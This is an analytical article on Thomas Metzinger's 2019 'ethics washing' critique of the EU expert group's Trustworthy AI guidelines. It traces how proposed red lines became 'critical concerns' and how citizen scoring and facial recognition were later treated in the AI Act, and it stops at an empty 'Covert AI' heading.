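# Thomas Metzinger's "Ethics washing made in Europe" and the EU expert group on artificial intelligence

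## The EU expert group and the drafting of its ethics guidelines, 2018 to April 2019

The Berlin newspaper *Der Tagesspiegel* published "Ethics washing made in Europe", an essay by the German philosopher Thomas Metzinger, in April 2019. The essay is about the Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI ("the Guidelines"), a voluntary text that a panel of 52 experts had just delivered to the European Commission, the executive body of the European Union. Metzinger sat on the panel and helped write the text. He alleged that pressure from industry had softened a list of "red lines", uses of AI that should not happen whatever their benefits. He also accused companies of "ethics washing", which means using ethical talk, boards or codes to look responsible while avoiding or delaying binding rules.

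Part of that allegation concerns what the text contained at different dates, which can mostly be settled from drafts and meeting papers. It is harder to establish who changed the text and why, because the evidence is mostly what members told journalists.

### The group and its mandate

The Commission has around 700 expert groups, according to *The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (Smuha, 2019). Nathalie Smuha coordinated this group at the Commission and wrote the paper afterwards in a private capacity, so it is an insider's account and in places a defence. Expert groups usually draft an opinion or a report, which the Commission is free to use or ignore, and they cannot make binding law. Smuha answers critics who blamed the experts for producing a voluntary text by pointing to this limit and noting that the Commission had ordered a voluntary text.

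The order came from the Commission's AI strategy of April 2018, which had three aims: more investment, preparation for social and economic change, and "an adequate ethical and legal framework". The official register entry, reproduced in EU Monitor's *High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence* (2018), classes the group as informal and temporary and shows that the Commission recruited its members through an open call between 9 March and 9 April 2018. The group had to write the Guidelines, for people who build and use AI, and a set of Policy and Investment Recommendations ("the Policy Recommendations"), for EU institutions and national governments. The register also lists help with preparing legislative proposals among the group's tasks. So ethics was not meant to replace law under the mandate, although the Guidelines were due before the Policy Recommendations.

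At the first meeting, on 27 June 2018, the Commission appointed Pekka Ala-Pietilä as chair and split the members into two working groups, one for the Guidelines and one for the Policy Recommendations. The Commission director Lucilla Sioli recounted this in *First workshop of the High-Level Expert Group on AI* and also recalled a shared wish for simple and practical guidance. The group had six months to draft the Guidelines and three more to complete the final version. Smuha reports heavy criticism of these deadlines, "not least from within" the group. In November 2018 the group paused work on the Policy Recommendations, including the talks on legislation, because it feared missing the deadline for the Guidelines.

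### The 52 members

The Commission wanted members from many backgrounds. Telecompaper's *EC launches AI Alliance, names 52-strong AI expert group* (2018) listed 30 men and 22 women, from organisations including Google, BMW, Bayer, Santander and the European consumer organisation BEUC. Metzinger, a professor at the University of Mainz, represented the European University Association.

How far industry dominated the group depends on how its members are counted. In *No red lines*, the German-language journalists Klöver and Fanta counted 23 members from companies, or 26 with trade associations included, which is exactly half the group. They also counted ten organisations working on consumer protection and civil rights, and only four experts in ethics. (The English version of their article appeared on the website of AlgorithmWatch, a Berlin non-profit that had belonged to the group until October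 2018.) If these categories do not overlap, they add up to 40 and leave out 12 members. Smuha's description of the membership suggests that these included trade unionists and academics in law, computer science and engineering.

The figure of four ethicists is the least certain of these numbers. *Philosophers Appointed To High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence*, published on Daily Nous, a news site for academic philosophers, lists Mark Coeckelbergh, Luciano Floridi, Eric Hilgendorf and Metzinger among the members who work in philosophy. Hilgendorf is mainly a criminal lawyer. But Klöver and Fanta themselves call another member, Virginia Dignum, an ethicist, which makes the total four without Hilgendorf and five with him. Either way, professional ethicists were a small minority in a group whose first job was to write an ethics text.

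Ursula Pachl, who represented BEUC in the group, thought its composition was "too industry-dominated". As an example, Pachl counted three voices for the software company SAP: its own AI expert Markus Noga, the trade association Digitaleurope, and the chair, Ala-Pietilä, who sat on SAP's supervisory board. Pachl also noted that the group had no academic expert on data protection.

Smuha answers that the group had to adopt its texts by consensus and would vote only if consensus failed, so no interest could impose its views on the others. That is true, but the same rule also makes it easy to take out strong wording, because a member who wants a text to forbid a practice has to persuade all the others, any of whom can resist just by continuing to object.

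Any member could also refuse to sign the guidelines and attach a dissenting opinion, but nobody did, and Metzinger signed with the rest. Signing committed members to the document as a whole, though according to a note on its first page they did not necessarily agree with every statement in it.

### What the Guidelines contain

The group published the final Guidelines on 8 April 2019. Their central idea is "Trustworthy AI", which should be lawful, ethical and robust. Robust means that it should not cause accidental harm through technical or social failings. The group derived four principles from fundamental rights: respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness, and "explicability", which roughly means that people can understand how a system works and why it reached a decision.

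From the principles the group drew seven requirements:

- human oversight of the system, and respect for people's own choices
- safe and reliable technology
- protection of privacy and careful handling of data
- transparency
- fair treatment of different groups, without discrimination
- attention to the effects on society and the environment
- accountability for the system and its results

A long list of questions helps a company or public office check its own system against each requirement. The experts did not think this assessment list was ready, and they persuaded the Commission to run a trial of it. The European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* records that the trial ended in December 2019 and led to a final list in July 2020. The Guidelines have no legal force, so an organisation that ignores them faces no penalty under them, although it may break some other law.

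Several of these features were new in the final version. Between the public draft of December 2018 and the final text, the number of components rose from two to three, while the principles fell from five to four and the requirements from ten to seven. The group dropped the principle of beneficence ("do good"), which Smuha counts among the most disputed points. It added the third component because readers had complained that the draft mixed up ethics and law, which some of them saw as a drift towards ethics washing. The group also set up a small "legal task force" to go through the text and remove that impression. It had therefore already heard the charge of ethics washing some months before Metzinger's essay came out.

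The final text also gained a passage on trade-offs. The Guidelines state that some fundamental rights, such as human dignity, are absolute and that nobody may weigh them against other goods. They add that where no ethically acceptable trade-off exists, the development and use of the system "should not proceed in that form". Metzinger told Klöver and Fanta, "There are no more non-negotiable ethical principles in this document," which is wrong if taken literally. But the Guidelines don't name any use of AI to which these limits apply, so a developer has to work out alone whether a given product crosses them.

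### From "red lines" to "critical concerns"

The group at first intended to name such uses. Slides for its meeting in Helsinki on 8 and 9 October 2018, which the European Commission put online, include a diagram of the planned framework with a box labelled "Red Lines".

A draft that leaked later that year set out the plan in a section headed "Red Lines for the application of AI", which listed applications that "should not happen on EU-territory". The law firm Freshfields, which had taken part in the group's workshops, quoted the section in a blog post, *EU presents draft AI ethical guidelines*. The list was open-ended, so the drafters expected to add to it. The leaked text was probably the advance version published by the news outlet Politico, to which *A sneak peek at the European Union Ethics Guidelines for AI*, a blog post on the Politecnico di Milano website, directed readers. Freshfields'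 quotations do not include the wording of each prohibition, so they do not show how strict the individual red lines were or what exceptions they allowed.

The label changed in the *Draft Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, which the expert group (AI HLEG) released for public comment on 18 December 2018. The corresponding section is titled "Critical concerns raised by AI", and it covers uses that raise serious worries but that the text does not declare forbidden. At the start of the section, the members wrote that it had "sparked lively discussions" and that they "did not reach agreement" on how far the listed areas raised concerns. They asked the public for help on this point and warned that they might shorten the list later.

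All four uses that Metzinger remembers proposing as red lines appear in both the December draft and the final Guidelines. The table shows how each text handles them, along with the long-term risks, which were treated differently.

| Subject | On Metzinger's list of red lines? | Draft of 18 December 2018 | Final Guidelines, 8 April 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identification without consent | Yes: automated identification by facial recognition | "Strong concerns" unless existing law or the protection of core values clearly warrants it; the default assumption is that the person has not consented | New title, "Identifying and tracking individuals with AI"; existing law must clearly warrant the use; where consent is the legal basis, it must be meaningful and verified |
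| Covert AI | Yes: AI systems that operate in disguise | People must always know whether they are dealing with a human or a machine; human-like robots need careful ethical assessment | The same duty in nearly the same words |
| Citizen scoring | Yes: scoring "as it happens in China" | General moral scoring by public authorities endangers freedom and autonomy; narrower scoring needs transparency and, ideally, an opt-out | The same warning, now for private actors too; any scoring needs a clear justification; people need an opt-out or a way to challenge the score |
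| Lethal autonomous weapons | Yes, including research on them | "Fundamental ethical concerns"; support for the European Parliament's call for a legally binding position; a remark that such weapons can also reduce collateral damage | The same concerns and the same support; no remark about collateral damage |
| Long-term risks | Not as reported; a separate section | Names artificial consciousness, artificial moral agents and self-improving general AI, with a footnote arguing each case | A short general paragraph; the examples survive only in a footnote, which adds that many members find them unrealistic |

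The change from a prohibition to a concern therefore happened between October and 18 December 2018, almost four months before the essay. The public consultation came afterwards. It ran until 1 February 2019 and drew over 500 comments, according to the European Commission's *Draft Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2018). Some comments asked for a gentler text. The Center for Data Innovation (2019), a think tank friendly to the technology industry, feared that the draft's negative tone would put European students off careers in AI. Smuha reports that others found the tone too optimistic. These comments may have affected the final wording, but they cannot explain the loss of the red lines, which had already been removed.

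Between December and April, the text became stricter in some places and weaker in others. The paragraph on scoring became broader, and the paragraph on weapons lost its one argument in favour of them. But the December draft also contained a red line that wasn't labelled as one. In a list of citizens' rights, outside the section on concerns, the AI HLEG had written that citizens "should never be subject to systematic scoring by government". In the corresponding paragraph of the final Guidelines, the group dropped that sentence, noted that AI could harm citizens' rights, and called for safeguards. Of all the differences between the two published texts, this one fits Metzinger's description best, because it replaced an absolute prohibition with a requirement to justify the use.

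### The long-term section

The dispute over long-term risks was separate and, by Smuha's account, the fiercest. In December, the subsection on these risks already included a warning that it had proved "highly controversial". According to the subsection, the scenarios were speculative and perhaps very improbable, but the possible harm was large enough to justify some research into them.

Most of the substance was in the footnotes. One dealt with artificial consciousness, or AI systems with subjective experience. According to the footnote, building such systems, if possible, could create large amounts of suffering in non-biological beings, some of which might need rights. Laboratories in France, the United States and Japan had already declared artificial consciousness their goal. Another footnote dealt with artificial moral agents, which make moral judgments by themselves and act on them. Such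 agents might make it hard to keep humans responsible. The last dealt with a general AI that designs ever more capable successors without supervision. Even if its designers had carefully built human values into it, those values might not survive the process.

Metzinger researches consciousness, and Klöver and Fanta name him among the members behind the section. The final Guidelines keep a few sentences under the heading "Potential longer-term concerns", which recommend keeping such risks in view and assessing them regularly. Klöver and Fanta overstate the change slightly when they write that the section "disappeared completely". The Guidelines do omit the case for taking each scenario seriously and any mention of machine suffering. The remaining footnote records a difference of opinion without giving either side's reasons.

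### Who changed the text

Metzinger told the journalists Klöver and Fanta that the group first gave him and Urs Bergmann, who developed algorithms for the online retailer Zalando, the job of defining the red lines. The two held several workshops and then presented their list. He said the industry representatives then pressed for the term to be removed from the whole document. Pachl gave the journalists much the same account and named Cecilia Bonefeld-Dahl, the head of Digitaleurope, whose members include Google, Facebook, Apple, Amazon and Microsoft. According to Pachl, Bonefeld-Dahl played down the risks of AI in the discussions and made sure that the term "red lines" was removed. Bonefeld-Dahl declined to comment.

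The slides and the leaked draft show that red lines were part of the plan, and the December draft shows that they were gone. The claim that industry pressed for their removal rests on two witnesses, and no document confirms it. The witnesses come from different organisations and agree with each other, which gives their account some weight. But both were on the losing side of the argument, and Pachl was then sharing responsibility with Bonefeld-Dahl for drafting the Policy Recommendations, where the two disagreed about the need for stricter laws. The account is plausible, because a trade association that saw little need for new legislation had an obvious reason to dislike a list of things that "should not happen". However, the wording of the December draft would fit equally well with a wider disagreement in which industry was only the loudest party.

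Opposition to the long-term section came from academics rather than industry. Klöver and Fanta report that Dignum and Floridi threatened to leave the group if the concerns stayed in the document. This is the weakest testimony in the affair, because the article attributes the threats to no named witness and quotes neither Dignum nor Floridi. Smuha does not mention threats, but confirms that members argued about general AI and artificial moral agents "until the last hour of the last meeting" before they adopted the text. Most accepted that long-term risks deserved attention, but they could not agree that these two were risks.

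Smuha adds that on the most controversial points, including this one, members often did not divide by stakeholder group. This is a weaker general defence of the process than it seems, because Smuha's examples are general AI and the principle of beneficence, and Smuha does not mention the red lines. But even on the red lines, members divided less neatly by group than the membership counts suggest. Bergmann, who worked on the list with Metzinger, was one of the 23 members from companies.

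## What Metzinger's essay argued and how others replied

Metzinger's *Ethics washing made in Europe* came out within a day of the Guidelines. *Der Tagesspiegel* ran it in English, and its policy briefing ran a German version. Metzinger opens with the "really good news" that Europe had taken the lead in the worldwide debate on AI ethics. He then calls the Guidelines a compromise "of which I am not proud". In later passages, which the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre republished as an *Expert commentary*, he calls their central idea "conceptual nonsense". The praise and the attack are compatible, because Metzinger objects mainly to what the group left out and to how companies use ethics debates.

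### Whether a machine can be trustworthy

Metzinger argues that only people can be trustworthy or untrustworthy, so the phrase "Trustworthy AI" is a mistake. He also worries that if an untrustworthy company or government has good, robust AI, it will behave badly more effectively. He concludes that talk of Trustworthy AI is really about developing future markets, and that ethics debates serve as "elegant public decorations" for an investment strategy.

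Some philosophers would accept the first step of Metzinger's argument. Bareis explains in *The trustification of AI* (2024) that the usual approach to technology treats trustworthiness as reliability, meaning the probability that a thing will do its job under given conditions for a given time. Philosophers such as Annette Baier and Karen Jones think trust involves more, including goodwill and the possibility of betrayal. Jones gives the example of an old car, which can be reliable but not trustworthy because it has no will. Metzinger sides with them in an unresolved dispute, so his word "nonsense" is too strong.

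Smuha reports that critics of the draft had already objected that trust exists only between persons, and that the expert group answered them with a new paragraph in the final text. There, "trustworthy" describes the whole arrangement of technology, people and organisations, not just the machine. The group had already leaned toward this view in its December draft, where it counted trust in laws and in the governance of companies as part of trust in AI. On this reading, an untrustworthy company cannot have Trustworthy AI, however robust its software. That deals with the conceptual objection but only partly with the practical one, because a company completes the assessment list itself and no outsider has to check the answers.

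The claim about markets doesn't depend on the philosophy. In the December draft, the AI HLEG wrote openly that trust would speed up the adoption of AI and that ethics could help Europe develop "a unique brand of AI". The Center for Data Innovation dismissed this as "wishful thinking". It argued that consumers in the EU and the United States trust digital technology about equally, although American privacy rules are looser, and that price and quality matter more to buyers. In a 2021 interview with the German university magazine Forschung & Lehre, Metzinger himself called the basic European approach "goldrichtig" (exactly right) and said that ethically trustworthy technology might win back some of the ground Europe had lost to Silicon Valley and China. So in 2019 he probably objected less to selling trustworthy technology than to doing so before anyone had set firm limits.

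### Vagueness and long-term risks

In the essay, Metzinger calls the Guidelines "lukewarm, short-sighted and deliberately vague". He also accuses the group of using rhetoric to cover up hard problems, such as explainability.

Klöver and Fanta, who criticized the Guidelines in other ways, found them "remarkably concrete" compared with earlier voluntary codes. For example, the group asks developers to assess a system's effects on fundamental rights before they build it. It also wants people to be able to demand an explanation when an AI system has a decisive influence on their lives. But this second example partly supports Metzinger, because the group could not say how developers should meet the demand. The journalists point out that researchers were still looking for a way to provide such explanations. Sabine Köszegi, a member of the group, told them that its work had above all shown the need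 for more research on the problem.

It is harder to show that the vagueness was deliberate. The Center for Data Innovation, which wanted a text friendlier to business, also complained about vagueness. It objected that the draft did not define "high standards of accountability" and that it proposed a right to human review of decisions without saying what the right would involve, so that most businesses could not commit to it. So at least some allies of industry saw vagueness as a problem. And 52 people who have to agree on a text within nine months are likely to write some vague sentences unintentionally.

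Luciano Floridi, an Oxford philosopher who belonged to the group, gave a fuller defence in *Establishing the rules for building trustworthy AI*, published in May 2019. He cites Metzinger's essay as one of two examples of criticism. He concedes that the Guidelines are not very original, but thinks originality would have been a bad sign after more than half a century of discussion. He worries that, with more than 70 sets of AI principles already in circulation, a company could pick whichever one best justified what it was already doing. Floridi argues that an authoritative European text solves this problem by giving everyone the same benchmark.

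This is a good argument for one standard instead of seventy. However, a benchmark only helps if some products fail it, and the Guidelines mostly leave it to the company to decide whether its product does. Floridi discloses that Google, also a member of the group, had funded some of his research on the ethics of algorithms, alongside public funders. He does not discuss the dropped red lines or the long-term section, which Klöver and Fanta say he wanted removed.

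Metzinger overstates his case when he writes that the Guidelines ignore long-term risks, since a short paragraph and a footnote on them survived. He conceded to Klöver and Fanta that the scenarios were very unlikely, but insisted that this was no reason to leave them out. The day after the Guidelines appeared, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström (2019) wrote in a blog post, *The European Commission's Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, that he shared Metzinger's disappointment and agreed with his remarks about "ethical white-washing". He disclosed that the two had worked together on passages for the Guidelines, without success. He therefore had a stake in the matter, and his support adds little independent evidence about why the group rejected the material.

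### The missing prohibitions

According to the essay, the "genuine normative substance" of the text had been "destroyed" at three levels: long-term risks, concrete applications and case studies. The detailed accusation that industry members pushed out the red lines rests on the interviews with Klöver and Fanta. Neither Smuha nor Floridi answers this accusation. Smuha lists covert AI, the tracking of individuals and autonomous weapons as "critical concerns" without mentioning that anyone had proposed banning them.

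In the public consultation, the Center for Data Innovation opposed a prohibition, objecting to the December draft's sentence against systematic government scoring of citizens. It pointed out that schools across Europe score their pupils, and that software might make the marks less subjective. It accepted that China was abusing its social credit system, but thought this no more discredited the technology than prisons discredit steel.

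The point about schools is a fair criticism of the drafting, because the sentence, read literally, would forbid exam marks in state schools. The group could have fixed this by limiting the prohibition to general scores for moral character, which the same draft described a few pages later, but it deleted the prohibition instead. The group received hundreds of other comments, and there is no evidence that the Center's caused the deletion. Still, the episode shows how a reasonable complaint about wording can lead to a rule being dropped, which is close to what Metzinger says happened in the meetings.

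Consumer and digital rights groups shared Metzinger's view of the process. The digital rights group Access Now criticised the Commission for appointing "a majority of business representatives", although business held no more than half the seats. Access Now's *Algorithmic accountability* also argues that the imbalance gave industry's concerns too much weight. Ursula Pachl of the consumer group BEUC called voluntary guidelines "far too little" and wanted the debate to turn to legislation on product safety, data protection and liability, including who pays when several companies have contributed to a faulty system.

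### Ethics debates as a way to buy time

Metzinger's broadest charge is that industry "organizes and cultivates ethical debates to buy time". He argues that these debates distract the public and prevent or at least delay effective law. While a society is discussing principles, no statute interferes with a company's business model. He told Klöver and Fanta that politicians sometimes stage such debates too, as a substitute for regulating. Times Higher Education reported that he repeated the charge to university leaders at a conference in Paris, saying that ethics washing was "everywhere right now".

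The AI HLEG stated in the December draft that the Guidelines were not a substitute for regulation and were not meant to deter it, and repeated this in the final version. This disclaimer is the obvious reply, but it shows only what the group intended. Companies can use a text to gain time even if everyone who wrote it sincerely wants legislation.

Smuha's stronger reply is that the Guidelines were one part of a larger programme. Many EU laws already applied to AI, the Commission was speeding up its review of several of them, and nobody had declared a moratorium on new ones. The same experts also had a mandate to recommend legislation. Smuha compares critics who look only at the Guidelines to someone who looks at a single flower in a flowering meadow. Whether the programme delayed legislation depends on what happened after 2019. In April of that year, critics could point to one concrete delay,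 the pause in the group's own talks on legislation. Klöver and Fanta note that the pause suited Digitaleurope and its member companies, but that doesn't show that the companies arranged it.

The public reactions of business groups fit Metzinger's account but don't prove it. The Center for Data Innovation praised the project for being non-binding but worried that a planned scheme for endorsing the Guidelines might become "backdoor regulation". The internet industry association eco (2019) welcomed the final text on the day of publication, under a headline about promoting "societal discourse". Companies trying to delay regulation would have reacted this way, but so would companies that wanted guidance and disliked red tape.

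Floridi comes closest to defending the order of events that Metzinger attacks. He thinks that regulation can be premature or stifle useful innovation, and that ethics is more flexible. Yet he also holds that AI needs both law and ethics, and he names facial recognition as a subject on which ethics could shape new legislation. His "soft ethics" concerns what should be done beyond complying with the law. For example, the law may allow a hospital to leave a medical decision entirely to an algorithm, but there may still be ethical reasons not to. Soft ethics therefore adds to the law without competing with it, but it doesn't help with the uses on Metzinger's list, where the dispute was about whether to ban them outright.

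### Where the term "ethics washing" came from

Metzinger did not coin the term "ethics washing", though some websites, among them You On AI's *Ethics Washing*, say he did. Wagner (2018), a book chapter titled *Ethics as an escape from regulation*, already had "ethics-washing" in its subtitle. A note there credits Chris Marsden, a scholar of internet law, who spoke at a conference in Cambridge on 29 May 2018, a month before the expert group first met. The word is modelled on "greenwashing". According to Seele and Schultz (2022), in *From Greenwashing to Machinewashing*, the biologist Jay Westerveld coined that term in 1986 for hotels that asked guests to reuse towels for the sake of the planet, while keeping quiet about the savings on laundry.

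Wagner's chapter also contains an early critique of the Commission's plan to base its ethics guidelines on the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, which is already law. Wagner asks why the Commission did not simply call for companies to respect those rights. He argues that restating them as voluntary ethics turned them into "potential" rights, which people cannot claim in court and which would become binding only after companies had violated them often and publicly enough. Metzinger, by contrast, called the anchoring of the Guidelines in European fundamental values "excellent". The expert group partly addressed Wagner's concern when it separated "lawful" from "ethical" in the final version.

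Wagner proposed six minimum conditions for taking an ethical framework seriously, and they offer a fairer test of the Guidelines than the label "ethics washing" does:

- **Outside participation.** The group consulted the public, although only after it had written a draft.
- **Independent outside oversight.** The Guidelines provide for none that is compulsory.
- **Openness about why decisions were taken.** The group published a summary of the comments and its responses, but no public record explains the removal of the red lines.
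- **A stable and justified list of standards.** The group derived its list from fundamental rights, though the list changed between the two versions.
- **No replacement of fundamental rights by ethics.** The group said this explicitly.
- **A clear account of how the framework relates to law, especially when they conflict.** The group explained the relationship, but for conflicts it said only that society "should endeavour to align them".

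The Guidelines do worst on oversight, the condition that matters most if companies have an interest in appearing more ethical than they are.

### What Metzinger praised and what he proposed

Despite his criticisms, Metzinger called the Guidelines the best text in the world on the subject and said that the United States and China had "nothing comparable". He also found the choice of abstract principles "at least acceptable". His comparison was reasonable at the time, though it is hard to test because it depends on what one wants from such a text. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, also used the concept of Trustworthy AI in its own AI principles, published a month later. Smuha notes that the OECD's version was more abstract and had no practical assessment list.

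Because the expert group had failed to set red lines, Metzinger looked for another body to set them. He ruled out the United States under Donald Trump as "morally discredited", and China because of its mass surveillance. That left the new European Commission, due to take office later in 2019. He also called on universities and civil society to take the discussion away from industry, and warned that the chance to influence the future of AI would end within a few years.

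These proposals divide the work sensibly. Universities can develop arguments for a prohibition without the consent of the companies it would affect, but they cannot impose one. The Commission can propose laws, and Metzinger told Klöver and Fanta that the rules had to be "binding, enforceable and democratically fully legitimised". The international part is less consistent. In the essay he refused to accept China as a source for serious ethical discussion, yet he told the journalists that a global agreement had to include both China and the United States, because otherwise research would move to wherever it was unrestricted. These positions are compatible if Europe sets its own standards first and negotiates afterwards, but he did not explain what would persuade the other two to negotiate.

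### The later dispute among scholars

The essay soon became a standard academic reference for ethics washing. Seele and Schultz include its sentence about buying time in a table of definitions from the literature. The table also includes Floridi's definition of "digital ethics lobbying", also from 2019, as the misuse of digital ethics to delay, weaken or escape necessary laws. This is nearly the same as Metzinger's charge, so the two philosophers agreed that the practice exists and is wrong but disagreed about whether the Guidelines served it.

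Seele and Schultz's own definition shows why that is difficult to decide. They prefer the word "machinewashing" and define it as a strategy by which organisations mislead others about ethical AI. This can include lobbying against stricter rules. The Guidelines are a poor example under this definition, because they state openly that they are voluntary. A company that cited them in public while quietly lobbying against a law would be a much better example. Metzinger's essay conflates the two cases, since its title and standfirst present the text as ethics washing but its best argument is about the conduct of companies.

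Other scholars worried that accusations of ethics washing were discrediting ethics itself. In *From Ethics Washing to Ethics Bashing*, Elettra Bietti agrees that companies have used the word "ethics" as a façade for deregulation and self-regulation, but warns against concluding that ethics is worthless. Bietti argues that moral philosophy does not commit anyone to self-regulation, but helps people question any practice, including ethics boards and voluntary codes, and see it within its legal, political and economic setting. The warning would apply to readers who took from Metzinger's essay only that ethics guidelines are a trick, but not to Metzinger, who wanted more demanding ethics as well as law.

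Van Maanen (2022), in *AI Ethics, Ethics Washing, and the Need to Politicize Data Ethics*, puts some of the blame on ethicists. Van Maanen suggests that conventional ethics' focus on principles, dilemmas and theory may help to explain its weakness against the technology industry. The remedy, as the title indicates, is to treat data ethics as a political matter. This criticism applies easily to the Guidelines, because a company can endorse every principle and requirement in them without giving anything up. A red line would require somebody to stop a practice. But the group could not agree on the prohibitions, so a more political ethics would have faced the same opposition more openly.

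The term "ethics washing" has spread beyond companies. In a guest post on Daily Nous, *When There's no Fun in Funding*, philosophers apply it to research funding and describe it as invoking ethical principles "without any real intention of taking them seriously". That definition depends on sincerity, which outsiders can seldom check. Metzinger's version is easier to test because he claimed that talk about ethics would delay binding law.

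## What became of the proposed red lines in EU policy and law, 2019 to 2026

Soon after Metzinger's essay, the High-Level Expert Group on AI called for a ban on the mass scoring of individuals, which it had left out of the Guidelines. The call appeared in the group's *Policy and investment recommendations for trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2019), published on 26 June, eleven weeks after the Guidelines.

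### The Policy Recommendations of June 2019

The experts were less clear about the other uses on Metzinger's list than about scoring. ALLAI, which group member Virginia Dignum co-founded, puts the scoring ban first in the list of highlights in its *Policy and Investment Recommendations for Trustworthy AI*. The experts asked only for restraint from "unjustified" tracking and identification through biometric recognition, which includes facial recognition. VentureBeat's *EU AI experts urge nations to avoid mass surveillance* (2019) quotes their warning that a pervasive surveillance system would be "extremely dangerous if pushed to extreme levels". But Smart Cities Dive reported that they also wanted clear and strict rules for national security surveillance, so they evidently expected some of it to continue.

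The experts proposed that organisations using covert AI be required to "disclose that in reality the system is non-human", according to JURIST's *EU policy experts recommending limiting AI surveillance* (2019). They also urged EU countries to join the international debate about restricting autonomous weapons. They invited scientists to discuss a possible moratorium on developing offensive autonomous weapons, according to *Will the EU face AI's ethical, legal and political challenges*, published by COMECE, the body that represents Catholic bishops to the EU.

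The scoring ban shows that the group could agree on a prohibition. A ban aimed mainly at governments may have been easier to accept because it would have had little effect on the companies in the group. The experts also brought back the term "red lines" by recommending that further ones be defined in discussion with stakeholders, but they left that work to others.

Fanny Hidvegi, a group member from Access Now, welcomed the scoring ban but found the text too weak overall. In Access Now's *European Union more big words on AI but where are the actions*, Hidvegi called for "clarity on safeguards, red lines, and enforcement mechanisms" instead of more AI in every sector. The organisation mainly objected that the experts had put rapid adoption of AI ahead of precautions.

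The technology site The Verge pointed out that it was unclear whether a ban on mass scoring would also cover insurers, lenders and social media platforms. Access Now republished the article as *EU should ban AI-powered citizen scoring and mass surveillance, say experts*. It also mentions Metzinger's complaint that red lines had become "critical concerns". He made that complaint in April about the Guidelines, and he does not seem to have attacked the Policy Recommendations separately.

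### The White Paper and the article of 2020

On 19 February 2020, the European Commission published a White Paper, a consultation document that sketched a future law. The paper's "twin objective" was to promote the uptake of AI and address the risks of certain uses. It proposed requirements for high-risk AI rather than a list of bans.

Two months later, Metzinger and Mark Coeckelbergh, a philosopher of technology at the University of Vienna who also sat on the expert group, reviewed the White Paper in *Europe needs more guts when it comes to AI ethics*, published in Tagesspiegel Background. They thought the White Paper's best proposal was to check AI systems before anyone could sell them in Europe. They also praised it for linking AI to climate policy and for recognising risks to mental health.

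Metzinger's criticism of "trustworthiness" had softened. In 2019 he had called Trustworthy AI "conceptual nonsense". Now he and Coeckelbergh wrote that the phrase had "fundamental conceptual problems", since people could misuse even a robust and transparent system, but they called the Commission's continued emphasis on the ideal "ethically laudable". The philosophical objection is the same in both texts. The milder tone may be partly due to his co-author's influence, or to a fear that the Commission was about to drop ethics altogether.

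They objected mainly to the Commission's division of AI into high-risk and low-risk sectors. They argued that applications move between sectors and that risks change over time, so a product without the high-risk label could do harm somewhere unexpected. Lawmakers later partly addressed this objection in the AI Act, which applies across sectors and allows updates to the list of high-risk uses, but imposes few duties on systems outside the listed categories.

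The two philosophers also criticised the White Paper for omitting autonomous weapons, although the European Parliament had voted by 566 to 47 in 2018 for negotiations on a binding international ban. The philosophers asked whether the arms industry had intervened but offered no evidence that it had. The Commission may have left the weapons out simply because EU countries keep most decisions on defence for themselves.

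They were more specific about procedure, writing that the Commission had drafted the White Paper without direct input from the group, had not waited for its final results, and had let members learn of the publication from the press. They added that it had ignored the group's proposal for 720 professorships in AI ethics, and concluded that the few ethicists among the 52 members had been "nothing but a fig leaf". The Commission, by contrast, calls the group's work "central" to its approach and lists the White Paper among the policies that used the group's recommendations. Both accounts can be true, since officials could draw on the group's 2019 texts without talking to its members.

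### The AI Act: citizen scoring

The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, reached a compromise in December 2023 and signed the law in June 2024. Article 5 bans practices that nobody can use without endangering the EU's fundamental rights and values, as García Majado (2025) explains in *Prohibited AI Practices under the EU AI Act*. A company that breaks a ban risks a fine of up to €35 million or 7 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

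Citizen scoring came closer to a real red line than anything else on Metzinger's list. The 2021 proposal would have banned it only for public authorities. According to Fortune's *Ban facial recognition in all publicly accessible spaces* (2021), the EU's data protection regulators wanted to prohibit "any type" of social scoring. Members of the European Parliament then extended the ban to private companies, as European Business Review's *AI Act* (2023) reported, and the extension remained in the final law.

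The current wording appears in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act. Article 5 prohibits AI systems that evaluate or classify people "over a certain period of time" from their social behaviour or personal characteristics, if the score leads to either of two outcomes:

- bad treatment in "social contexts that are unrelated" to the ones the data came from
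- bad treatment that is "unjustified or disproportionate to their social behaviour or its gravity"

A city would probably break the first rule if it used such a score, based on parking fines, to decide who gets a nursery place. But an insurer that scores drivers on their driving might not break either rule. The preamble protects lawful evaluation for a specific purpose, so schools can still mark pupils. The legislators thus kept the prohibition and solved the drafting problem that the Center for Data Innovation had raised in 2019.

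### Facial recognition

The proposed ban on facial recognition was narrowed more during the legislative process. Silicon UK reported that a leaked draft of the Act would have banned "indiscriminate surveillance". The published proposal contained a narrower ban on live identification by the police, with exceptions. The data protection regulators called for a ban in all publicly accessible spaces. Smuha et al. (2021), in *How the EU can achieve legally trustworthy AI*, also wanted stronger limits on biometric identification and called the list of bans incomplete. In June 2023, Parliament adopted a negotiating position that the Law Society of Ireland's *EU ban for AI social-scoring and biometric profiling* (2023) describes as favouring a full ban on AI for biometric surveillance.

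The final text does not go that far. Article 5 forbids the police to use "'real-time' remote biometric identification systems in publicly accessible spaces", except where this is "strictly necessary" for any of three purposes. Police may use the systems to search for missing people and for victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation, to try to prevent a terrorist attack or an imminent threat to life, or to look for suspects in listed crimes that carry a maximum sentence of at least four years.

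Even then, a country must first pass a law that allows such use, and a court or independent authority must approve each case. In an emergency, police can start without approval if they request it within 24 hours. If the authority refuses, they must stop and delete the data.

Apart from its exceptions, the ban does not cover searches of recorded footage after a significant delay, which count as high-risk instead. It also does not apply in prisons or at border controls, which are not "publicly accessible spaces" according to the preamble. Companies that identify their customers' faces fall under data protection law instead. Metzinger's red line was automated identification by facial recognition in general, most of which is still possible under some conditions. However, the Act also prohibits building facial recognition databases by indiscriminately collecting images from the internet or security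 cameras, a measure he is not reported to have proposed.

### Covert AI

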